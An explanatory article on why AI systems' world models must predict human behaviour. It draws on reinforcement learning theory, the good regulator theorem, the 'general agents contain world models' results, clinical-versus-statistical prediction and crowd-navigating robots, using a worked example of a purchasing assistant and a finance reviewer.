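# Why the world models of AI systems must include people, and how predictions of human behaviour arise without explicit psychology

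## What a world model is, and what it means to model a person

A world model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Most research on world models concerns physical predictions, such as where a cup will end up when a robot arm pushes it, or what a camera will show after a left turn. But many AI systems now work in surroundings that consist largely of people. A software assistant that books travel or negotiates with a supplier can do very little unless somebody answers an email, agrees to a price or clicks a button. To predict what happens next, such a system mostly has to predict what people will do. A model of people is the part of a world model that predicts what humans will do, say or approve.

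An AI system can predict human behaviour even if nobody programmed any psychology into it, though some systems do explicitly model people's beliefs, desires and intentions. The definitions needed to explain this come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act.

### Policies, models and planning

A policy is a rule that takes an agent's current situation, called its state, and returns an action. A model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. *Model-Based RL*, a set of McGill University lecture slides based on Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), presents both as functions with these inputs. A thermostat that switches the boiler on below 19 degrees has a policy but no model, because it doesn't predict how warm the room will be in an hour.

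Platt, in *Planning and Learning*, uses "planning" for any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, even one that looks only one step ahead. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a one-step procedure for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two simulated environments that an agent explores through text. The agent proposes several candidate actions. For each distinct candidate, a world model predicts the next observation, and the system builds a successor state from that prediction and estimates that state's value to score the action. The "state" here is only what the agent has in its prompt (the task, recent observations and actions, and the available options), not the simulator's internal state, which is hidden from it.

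Because the future is rarely certain, researchers often write the model as a probability:

P(next state | state, action)

This stands for the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the chosen action. Some models list all the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Others, which Platt calls sample models, simulate one possible outcome at a time. Running a sample model many times and counting the results gives roughly the same information as the full list.

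Definitions of "world model" vary widely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that authors have extended the term even to implicit predictive structures inside large policies, but prefers a narrower, robot-centred definition. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, defines a world model by what it does, regardless of how engineers built it. Such a model takes a history and, optionally, candidate actions, and predicts how the task-relevant aspects of the environment may develop. This functional definition is the best fit for modelling people, because a language model (a system trained to predict text) has no part labelled "people" to look for.

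### Where the person enters the formula

Take an assistant that has to buy a piece of laboratory equipment for €4,000. It cannot spend the money itself. A human reviewer in the finance department reads each request and approves it, rejects it or sends it back with a question. The assistant's state contains the draft request, the remaining budget, the company's spending rules and a log of the reviewer's past decisions. It has two options: submit the request now, or spend a day getting a second price quote and attach that. Suppose its world model gives these (invented) probabilities:

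| Action | Approve | Question | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Attach a second quote | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If an approval is worth 1, a question 0.5 and a rejection 0, submitting now has an expected value of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Attaching the quote has an expected value of 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, or 0.75 after subtracting 0.1 for the lost day, so the assistant gets the quote before submitting. This is ordinary planning in which every number in the table is a prediction about a person.

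The point does not depend on the table. Let the next state consist of the reviewer's reply and everything else (the budget that remains, the status of the order). By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(reply, everything else | state, action) = P(reply | state, action) × P(everything else | state, action, reply)

The first factor on the right is a prediction of the reviewer. We can recover it from the left-hand side by adding up the probabilities of all the next states that contain a given reply. A world model that covers the reply therefore contains a model of the person, even if its designers didn't think of it that way. Suppose instead that the assistant only predicts whether the equipment gets ordered. If an order goes out exactly when the reviewer approves, the probability of an order equals the probability of approval. If orders also go through by other routes, the two probabilities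 differ, and the prediction of the reviewer is only part of what determines the probability of an order.

*Social World Models* (2025) makes a similar split, with one formula that predicts the other agents' actions from the current state and another that updates the state based on what everyone did. None of this establishes that a capable agent needs a world model, which would require a theorem, or that its predictions are accurate.

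People differ from cups and cameras as things to predict. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) names opacity, reflexivity and normativity as the distinctive properties of social worlds, and all three are present in the finance department. The assistant cannot observe what the reviewer thinks of a request. If the reviewer comes to believe that the assistant pads its figures, they will read later requests more critically, so the reviewer's beliefs about the assistant change the behaviour it is trying to predict. Much of what the reviewer does also follows from shared rules, such as the custom of attaching two quotes to requests above a certain amount, and these rules make the reviewer easier to predict.

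### Three things "modelling a person" can mean

Suppose the reviewer turned down most of the requests in the log that arrived on a Friday. An assistant that has learned this pattern can predict the reviewer's responses and hold a Friday request until Monday. It need not represent anything about the reviewer's mind to do this.

A different assistant might also represent mental states. It would estimate that on Fridays the reviewer believes the week's money is gone, or wants to avoid blame for overspending. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) calls an agent's representation of the mental states of its users or other agents a "mental world model", and distinguishes it from a physical world model.

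Explaining why the person acts requires still more. Perhaps the finance software sends out a spending report on Thursday night, and the reviewer becomes cautious after reading it on Friday morning. If the company moves the report to Monday night, an assistant that knows only the Friday pattern will keep avoiding Fridays, while one that knows the reason for it will expect the reviewer to be cautious on Tuesdays.

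In most cases, a system or person can have one of these abilities without another. An assistant could represent the reviewer's distrust of a certain supplier without knowing where it came from. A colleague might explain yesterday's rejection well and still be bad at predicting tomorrow's decision. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) describes a statistical formula that uses features like yearly income and number of children to predict whether a bank's client will default on a loan. The formula is not a "mechanistic" world model in the paper's stricter usage, because it doesn't represent events unfolding in time and treats the causes as a black box. Under the functional definition, a bank system that used the formula to choose whom to lend to would have a model of people, though a limited one.

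*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) contrasts world models as tools for understanding with world models as predictors, and argues that for physical world models, understanding should come first and prediction should serve it. This recommendation about what to build does not show that a system without understanding must predict badly, and it leaves open which should come first in models of people.

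### Explicit and implicit models

Models of people also differ in how they got into the system. An explicit psychological model has separate, named parts for mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) describes one that stores a social interaction as a sequence of records. Each record has separate slots for the scene, the observation, the estimated mental state, the action, the dialogue and an evaluation. An engineer can open a record and read the system's current estimate of what the other party is thinking.

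An implicit model is predictive information that researchers can find in a system's behaviour or internal activity, even though no designer built a labelled component for it. *Agentic World Modeling* describes an example called "silicon sampling", in which researchers give a language model a demographic profile and have it answer survey questions as a member of that group. Its answers align strongly with data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Nobody wrote a module for any group's political attitudes, so whatever produces the answers arose in training.

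An implicit model might still contain something that works just like a record of another person's beliefs, and only experiments on the particular system can settle whether it does. A system can also combine explicit psychological labels with implicit inference. *Social World Models* fills in structured psychological fields and then lets a language model infer what people will do, without estimating a separate transition model. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) uses "social world modelling" to cover both systems built to infer beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and language models that predict preferences and behaviour.

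### Prediction and psychology before AI

Psychologists and philosophers separated the prediction of behaviour from mental states long before language models existed. *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (Watson, 1913) defined psychology's goal as predicting and controlling behaviour, and proposed to do this without terms like consciousness, mind or mental state. Watson held that in a finished science, an observer who knew the stimulus could predict the response. Watson had tried a similar approach with birds in the Tortugas, rearing the young to tell habit from heredity and using nests and eggs to control the adults' behaviour, with modest success. Watson thought that doing the same with an educated European would take several lifetimes.

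This was behaviourism, which strongly influenced psychology until the rise of cognitive science from the 1960s onwards. B. F. Skinner, its best-known later figure, did not deny that inner states exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he held that they are "not relevant in a functional analysis", because explaining outward behaviour by inner behaviour leaves behaviour itself unexplained. The encyclopedia attributes the movement's decline mainly to its refusal to theorise about how people represent their surroundings. Years of reward for pointing at ice cream have no effect on someone who does not recognise the ice cream in front of them. Likewise, a second quote will not sway a reviewer who never noticed it was attached. Noam Chomsky also argued in 1959 that children produce sentences they have never heard, which a history of rewards seems too limited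 to explain.

These objections seriously weaken behaviourism as a theory of what produces behaviour, but they count less against the aim of predicting people without a psychological vocabulary. A predictor can have whatever internal machinery it needs, including machinery that tracks what the reviewer has noticed, without having a part that anyone labelled "belief".

Researchers in the statistical tradition pursued that aim without the doctrine. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of parole in Illinois that scored each prisoner by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists who judged the same kind of case were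 slightly better than Burgess's method at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons of predictions by clinicians and by statistical formulas in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his finding that the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, depending on which are counted. In one study, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota from their school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had those two numbers plus questionnaires, further tests and an interview. The clerk did about as well as the counsellors for the women (correlations with actual grades of 0.70 and 0.69) and better for the men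 (0.45 and 0.35).

Later evidence supported the same conclusion. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies. The formula was more accurate in 64, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the clinician was more accurate in 8. In most of those 8, the clinicians had more information than the formula.

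Recht argues that a statistical rule wins almost by definition on Meehl's problems, because they have a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data and scoring by averages. Approving or rejecting a €4,000 request fits these conditions, but an open-ended conversation with the reviewer about next year's budget does not. Meehl also recognised that a clinician may notice a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In his example, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but a clinician sees that the professor has a broken leg. The formulas replaced the expert's way of combining the facts, but some of the winning ones still had psychology among their inputs. One scale for predicting recovery after electroshock therapy, which beat the psychiatric staff in every outcome category, combined 30 ratings, some of them highly interpretive judgments of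 the patient's character.

By contrast, the philosopher Daniel Dennett kept the vocabulary of belief and desire but treated it as a tool for prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers how to play against a chess computer. A player has no hope of predicting its moves by working through its program, and even less by tracing its circuits. The player can instead ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and information, and expect that move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. The prediction does not depend on whether the computer really has beliefs, and it stays the same if one speaks of an "information-store" instead.

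Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes how to predict a person's behaviour by treating them as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires they ought to have in their position, and expecting them to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. (Inverse planning works in the other direction, inferring goals and beliefs from actions.) Dennett's method is coarse. It will not predict a politician's exact words, but it may well predict which side the politician will take. Applied to the reviewer, it might predict that she will ask for a second quote, because she wants to stay within budget and believes single quotes tend to be inflated.

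Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. In his example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and tells her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing the boss to dinner. A human listener expects a car to arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating a great many physical details, such as how the car will brake at a junction five miles away. Dennett grants that such prediction is possible in principle, but insists that the Martian would miss an objective pattern that holds across countless different physical movements, any of which would have brought the wine home.

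## Why an agent that plans well must predict people

An assistant can use a model of the finance reviewer to plan its requests, but an assistant without one might also get its requests approved, by following good habits that contain no information about how the reviewer responds. Whether success requires a model is partly a mathematical question, and the best-known attempt to settle it dates from 1970.

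### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied a simple setting in which a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. With a thermostat, S is the weather, R is the heating setting and Z is the room temperature. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by the outcome's entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

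Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If it always took the action whose outcome is already more common overall, the distribution of outcomes would become more lopsided and its entropy would fall. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state. It might still alternate at random between actions that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as needless complexity. The remaining regulator takes one action in each state, so its action is a function of the state, R = h(S). They call such a regulator a model of the system, and infer that a brain, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

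However, a function can have the same value for every input. Suppose the outcome is whether an order goes out, and the reviewer is in either a strict or a lenient mood. If an assistant never submits a request, no order goes out in either mood, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. The assistant's rule also involves no chance, so it satisfies the theorem without any information about the reviewer. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes this objection in general form and adds the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which also counts as successful because the temperature hardly varies.

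The theorem also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state. An assistant that could read the reviewer's mood off a screen would not need to predict it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets the theorem aside for neural networks because its premises rarely hold in practice.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem by changing what counts as a model. It considers agents that keep themselves and their surroundings within a set of acceptable states. An outside observer can always interpret the internal states of such an agent as beliefs about its surroundings, which change consistently as new sensor readings come in. This result covers every good regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's choice of interpretation, much as in Dennett's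 intentional stance. The assistant that never submits anything would presumably qualify with a belief that rules nothing out. To reach a stronger conclusion, a theorem has to assume more about the agent than success at one task.

### Competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do this in *General agents contain world models* by assuming that the agent can pursue many different goals. An assistant that never submits requests does very well at avoiding orders, but very badly when its goal is to get three approvals.

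The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, and does not change over time. The agent sees the whole state and does not randomise. It is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes a goal and a history and returns an action.

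The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Such goals can form a chain in which the agent must achieve each one before moving on, and the number of goals in the chain is its depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it must pick the more promising option.

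The agent does not have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best achievable probability)

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. With δ = 0.1, if the best possible agent would reach a goal 60% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside, how it was trained or whether its preferences are consistent.

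Now let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Theorem 1 states that anyone who can put goals to the agent and see its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of that probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer chains. For any failure rate below 1, a large enough n makes the error arbitrarily small.

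### How the agent's choices reveal the approval rate

Suppose the reviewer approves a standard request with probability 0.3, independently each time. The assistant has two buttons, A and B, and a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press A first, then submit ten requests and receive at most k approvals. Or it can press B first, then submit ten requests and receive more than k approvals. It has no influence over the decisions, so the only thing that matters is which button it presses. The number of approvals follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

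| k | At most k approvals | More than k approvals | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | B |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | A |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

An optimal assistant presses B for k = 2 and A for k = 3. Someone who sees only the button presses, and knows nothing about the reviewer, can infer that the approval rate lies between about 0.26 and 0.36, because a switch at that point is possible only in that range. Longer series of requests narrow the range.

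A less reliable assistant's choices give less information about the approval rate. With δ = 0.1, the assistant may press the worse button only if that button's chance of success is at least nine-tenths of the better one's. The ratio is well below that in every row of the table, so the switch stays where it was. With δ = 0.5, the assistant could first press A at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the range of possible approval rates widens.

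Each request adds two links to the chain (submitting it and getting a particular reply) and the button press adds one, so a series of m requests needs a goal of depth 2m + 1. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, Theorem 1 guarantees an error of at most 0.098 at n = 50 (enough for 24 requests) and at most 0.031 at n = 500 (enough for 249). With goals as long as n = 500, even an assistant with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, would reveal the approval rate to within 0.092.

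Repeating this procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the environment's whole table of probabilities. The proof uses only a small family of either-or goals like the one with the buttons, so the agent doesn't need to be competent at every goal of depth n.

But these goals are odd. No finance department asks for "at most three approvals in ten requests", and Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the class of goals feels unnatural. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would also suffice. That seems likely, but nobody has shown that a purchasing assistant's ordinary work is one of them. The theorem establishes that an assistant flexible enough to handle the either-or goals must make choices that encode the approval rate.

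### Agents with short horizons or a single goal

Theorem 2 of the same paper concerns myopic agents, which pursue only outcomes that must occur right after their first action. Their choices do not reveal the probabilities of those outcomes. To get an immediate approval, an assistant only has to know that attaching a second quote is more likely to work than submitting now. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same chance of success. Any choice is then optimal, so an optimal agent's choices are compatible with any value of that chance from 0 to 1.

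This result depends on goals that include no penalty for what the agent gives up, such as time. The assistant that weighed a second quote against a lost day also looked only one step ahead, but it had to know whether the quote would improve its prospects by more than the day was worth. A myopic agent that faces such trade-offs can therefore need some quantitative information about people, though less than a full table of probabilities.

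Harwood and colleagues measure how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment if the policy is optimal for a single goal. They start by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning which policy earns the most reward then provides n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent adds it up over a fixed period, discounts it or averages it over time.

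For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, the amount needed to write down the policy as a list of 20 choices among 5 actions. The environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1. So an assistant that serves one narrow purpose perfectly may still carry very little information about the people it deals with. The large amount of information in Theorem 1 comes from the range of goals.

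### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 randomly chosen steps. They then gave the agents either-or goals and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

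Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1. This violated the main assumption of Theorem 1, so the theorem provided no guarantee. The procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error of the more experienced agents only slightly, to 0.031. Low average failure seems to be enough for the procedure to work in practice, at least in a small artificial environment.

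The experiment is weaker evidence that capable agents develop world models on their own, because these agents were designed to learn one. Each agent estimated a table of transition probabilities from its experience and used it to plan. The procedure had no access to this table and inferred it from the agent's choices.

This also explains why more experience helped when deeper goals no longer did. If an agent plans consistently with a mistaken model, its choices reveal the mistake. An assistant whose model predicts that the reviewer approves half of all requests would first press A at k = 5, and the procedure would give an estimate of about 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 1 showing that an agent's choices reveal its model, accurate or not, if they are nearly optimal according to that model.

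### Agents that randomise, and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that choosing at random helps an agent avoid learning about its environment only up to a point. An assistant that tosses a coin to decide between the buttons succeeds half the time, whatever k is. Since no agent's success rate can exceed 1, the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5, and nothing about the reviewer can be learned from its choices.

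Below a failure rate of 0.5, however, the agent must favour the better button whenever the difference between them is large enough. Which button it presses more often then reveals the probability, though less precisely. For the reviewer, with P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's formula gives an error of at most about 0.18 with 24 requests and 0.043 with 249. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the limits are 0.098 and 0.031.

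Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals suffice. The goal "at most three approvals in ten requests" covers 176 orders in which approvals and refusals could arrive, and in the formal language each order is a separate alternative. Cifuentes uses goals with just two alternatives, such as either one approval or s requests in a row without any approval.

With P = 0.3, a single request has a 0.3 chance of approval. The chance of three requests in a row without approval is 0.7³, or 0.34, and for four in a row it is 0.7⁴, or 0.24. An optimal assistant would therefore choose the run when s = 3 and the approval when s = 4. That switch alone shows that the approval rate is between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten-request goals gave.

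In general, the error of this method falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n as the goals get longer, which is faster than the 1/√n of Theorem 1. The method also partly addresses the complaint about unnatural goals, because an agent needs to be good at far fewer tasks than the original theorem assumed, and those tasks are easier to state. However, a purchasing assistant would still rarely face such comparisons in its work.

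### From the environment to people

These theorems are about an environment, not people specifically, so applying them to the reviewer requires another premise, that the agent's success depends on how people respond. When it does, some of the transition probabilities are probabilities of human responses, and the theorems apply to them as they do to any others.

Whether this premise is true depends on the agent's job. A robot that sorts parcels in an empty warehouse could satisfy every assumption of Theorem 1 and contain no information about people. The premise is true for the purchasing assistant, because no equipment arrives unless someone approves the purchase, and for agents that negotiate, teach or sell. Many jobs lie in between. A program that writes software alone may need to predict only whether a compiler will accept its code, but once somebody has to review the code, it may need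 to predict the reviewer's response too.

How much the agent must predict also depends on how its goals describe the world. If any of three reviewers can approve a request and the goals mention only approval, the agent needs to know the chance that one of them approves, but not how they differ. If the goals mention only whether the equipment arrives, the theorem yields only the probability of arrival. An agent with goals about particular people will need a more detailed model of people than one whose goals concern people only as a group.

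The premise does not require people to be easy to predict. Suppose the reviewer decides by tossing a coin. No agent could foresee the decisions, and the failure rate doesn't penalise the agent for this because it compares the agent only with the best possible one. To choose the right button, the agent needs the correct probability, which is 0.5. Competence therefore requires accurate probabilities, which an agent can have even when it cannot predict individual decisions.

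### Where people strain the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but the assistant cannot see what the reviewer thinks of it. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about hidden variables, a question that Nayebi took up in 2026.

Cifuentes extends the theorem for randomising agents to partly hidden environments, with two restrictions. The goals refer to the true states, including those the agent cannot observe, so an agent might reach a goal without being able to tell. The agent also has unlimited time. After pressing the right button, it can act at random until the state it needs occurs, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need the true probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, nothing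 about those probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

The assistant's goals are of this observable kind (an email that says "approved") and have deadlines, so Cifuentes's extension doesn't show that the assistant must carry information about the reviewer's hidden opinion of it. If the replies depend only on things the assistant can see, such as the price and the remaining budget, the original theorem applies directly to the replies.

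The assumption that probabilities never change causes more trouble. A reviewer might approve half of all requests in January and a tenth in December, when the budget is nearly spent. An average of 0.3 would be wrong for both months. Adding the budget to the state solves this problem, but people also remember what happened to them and change in response to what others predict and do.

The probabilities drift if the state leaves out the history of past decisions, but including the whole history violates another assumption of the theorem, that the agent can return to any state. The proof relies on the agent returning to the same state many times and repeating the same action there, and a history that keeps growing never returns to an earlier value. Neither problem is serious for a reviewer who decides hundreds of routine requests by fixed rules, but for a negotiation with one supplier over a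 single contract, the theorem offers little more than an analogy.

Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, that is, a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does.

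The spending report makes the reviewer cautious. If the report and the caution always occur on the same day, an assistant that knows accurately how often they occur together can plan for any goal in that office without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know which is the cause once the company moves or abolishes the report. Human institutions often change their rules, so the causal theorem may be more relevant than the other theorem to an agent that works among people for years, although it requires more of the agent to begin with.

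The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee for rare responses, because its error bound can be large relative to their probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reviewer reports the assistant to the auditors after a request. For δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.021 at n = 50, about twice that probability, and 0.0066 at n = 500, still about two-thirds of it.

The button example shows why. In any series of up to 68 requests, it is more likely than not that no report occurs, so an optimal assistant choosing between "no reports" and "at least one report" would make the same choice as if reports never happened. Richens and colleagues accept that any agent with limited goals or an imperfect record may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. With people, these may be the responses that matter most, such as a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit. An agent can be highly competent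 by the standard of Theorem 1 and have almost no idea how likely such responses are.

### Information in the policy and its use

Even when all the assumptions hold, Theorem 1 concerns only what an outsider can calculate from the agent's choices. The agent could be an enormous lookup table that lists one action for every combination of goal and history. Anyone who looked up the ten-request goals would find the switch between k = 2 and k = 3 and could infer the approval rate. The table therefore contains an implicit model of the reviewer, even though no entry is the number 0.3 and no part of the table computes a forecast.

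Richens and colleagues state that their proof does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan, and that it supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Harwood and colleagues also do not say what form the information takes inside the agent. A neural network's internal activity determines its choices, so any information that can be inferred from the choices must be present in that activity in some form. Finding where it is and whether the network relies on it requires experiments on the network itself.

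The recovered number also does not identify the reviewer's reasons. A reviewer who fears overspending and one who distrusts the supplier might both approve 30% of requests, and an assistant that plans well would switch buttons at the same k for both.

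## What happens when planners ignore or misjudge people

Theorems can show that a competent agent's choices encode how people respond, but they can't show how much worse an agent does in practice when it leaves people out or misjudges them. Engineers have measured that loss with robots and in games. It was large where success depended on people's cooperation, but chess programs beat the best humans without any model of them.

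### The robot that freezes in a crowd

Suppose a robot has to cross a busy cafeteria. A typical planner predicts where each person will walk and then searches for a path that avoids them all. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how such a planner rates every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours, although a workable path usually exists.

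The obvious suspect is uncertainty. The further ahead a planner looks, the less it can say about where each walker will be, and soon the places where somebody might be cover the whole floor. Many engineers therefore tried to predict individual walkers more precisely. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that no amount of precision is enough. Suppose the planner knows exactly where each of n people will walk. It then has to choose the robot's path so as to minimise

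c(robot's path, path 1, path 2, …, path n)

where the cost c combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. The floor has a fixed area, and every extra person takes up more of it. The cost of even the best path therefore rises with n, until the robot has no acceptable way through. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading each person over more of the floor, but removing it does not solve the problem.

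People get through crowded rooms because others make way for them. Two colleagues walking shoulder to shoulder will move apart to let someone pass. If a robot's planner treats their paths as fixed, its world model leaves out how people respond to the robot.

Trautman's solution treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and assigns a probability to each complete set of paths. It multiplies the probabilities of the individual paths by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

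1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for two agents in the same spot, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at distance 3h. Sets of paths with near-collisions become very improbable, so in the most probable sets the walkers and the robot bend their paths around each other. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable set, then recalculates with new observations.

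Trautman rejected a simpler model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot picks, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, if a person keeps walking towards the robot, that evidence outweighs the initial assumption that the person will cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested these planners over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel six metres. An operator stopped it, and the run counted as unsafe, if it came within a metre of someone and neither the robot nor the person was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

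| What the planner assumed | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Walkers ignore the robot; each has several possible destinations | 126 | 63% |
| Walkers and robot avoid each other; each walker has one known destination | 89 | 28% |
| Walkers and robot avoid each other; each has several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner in the second row modelled each person more crudely than the one in the first row, yet its rate of unsafe runs was less than half as high. Accounting for the fact that people make way improved safety more than accounting for where they might be going. Another planner drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever a collision looked likely. It was safe by design, but it could not make progress through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

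The exact percentages depend partly on the set-up. The planner that expected no cooperation tended to move along the walls, which the robot could not steer precisely enough to do, so a robot with better steering might have narrowed the gap. The operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative planners consistently failed too.

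The assumption that people would make way also depended on their noticing the robot. The first version, which carried a laptop and a camera at a height of three feet, was nearly invisible to diners once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers then gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

### Why chess programs can ignore people

The strongest chess and Go programs learned by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. They beat human champions without playing humans in training. This works because chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

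The example of a corridor shows what is special about such games. An agent and another player walk towards each other, each keeping to their own left or right. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise block each other. The table gives the agent's payoff, then the other player's, in three versions of the game.

| Choices | Chase | Shared goal | Shared goal with a puddle |
|---|---|---|---|
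| Both left | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Both right | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Different sides | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the chase, the other player is a pursuer who wants to block the agent. If the agent tosses a coin, it escapes half the time, whatever the pursuer does. If the pursuer tosses a coin, no agent can escape more than half the time. Neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The agent's guaranteed payoff of 0.5 is the value of the game. The agent can work this out from the table without knowing anything about the pursuer.

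Chess and heads-up (two-player) poker have equilibrium strategies of this kind, and self-play with enough computing power can in principle find them. A model of the opponent could still help. If a human pursuer goes left 70% of the time, an agent that knows this can keep left and escape 70% of the time, though it can guarantee a 50% chance of escape without the model.

In the game with a shared goal, the agent's payoffs are the same as in the chase, but the other player wants to pass too. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself might settle on the left and score 1 every time. Among people who keep right, it would score 0, even though its strategy is part of an equilibrium. A coin toss still guarantees 0.5, half of what the agent could score if it knew the local custom. Because the payoff table is symmetrical,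 the agent cannot work out from it which side people use.

The puddle gives the players partly conflicting interests, because each prefers a different side. The agent can now guarantee itself at most 2/3, by keeping left a third of the time. It would get more if the two players passed each other on either side.

When an agent assumes that people play optimally, their mistakes can raise its score in a competitive game and lower it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the best possible opponent and expects a score of 3, but gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, it relies on the human to make the best move and expects 8, but gets 1 when the human errs.

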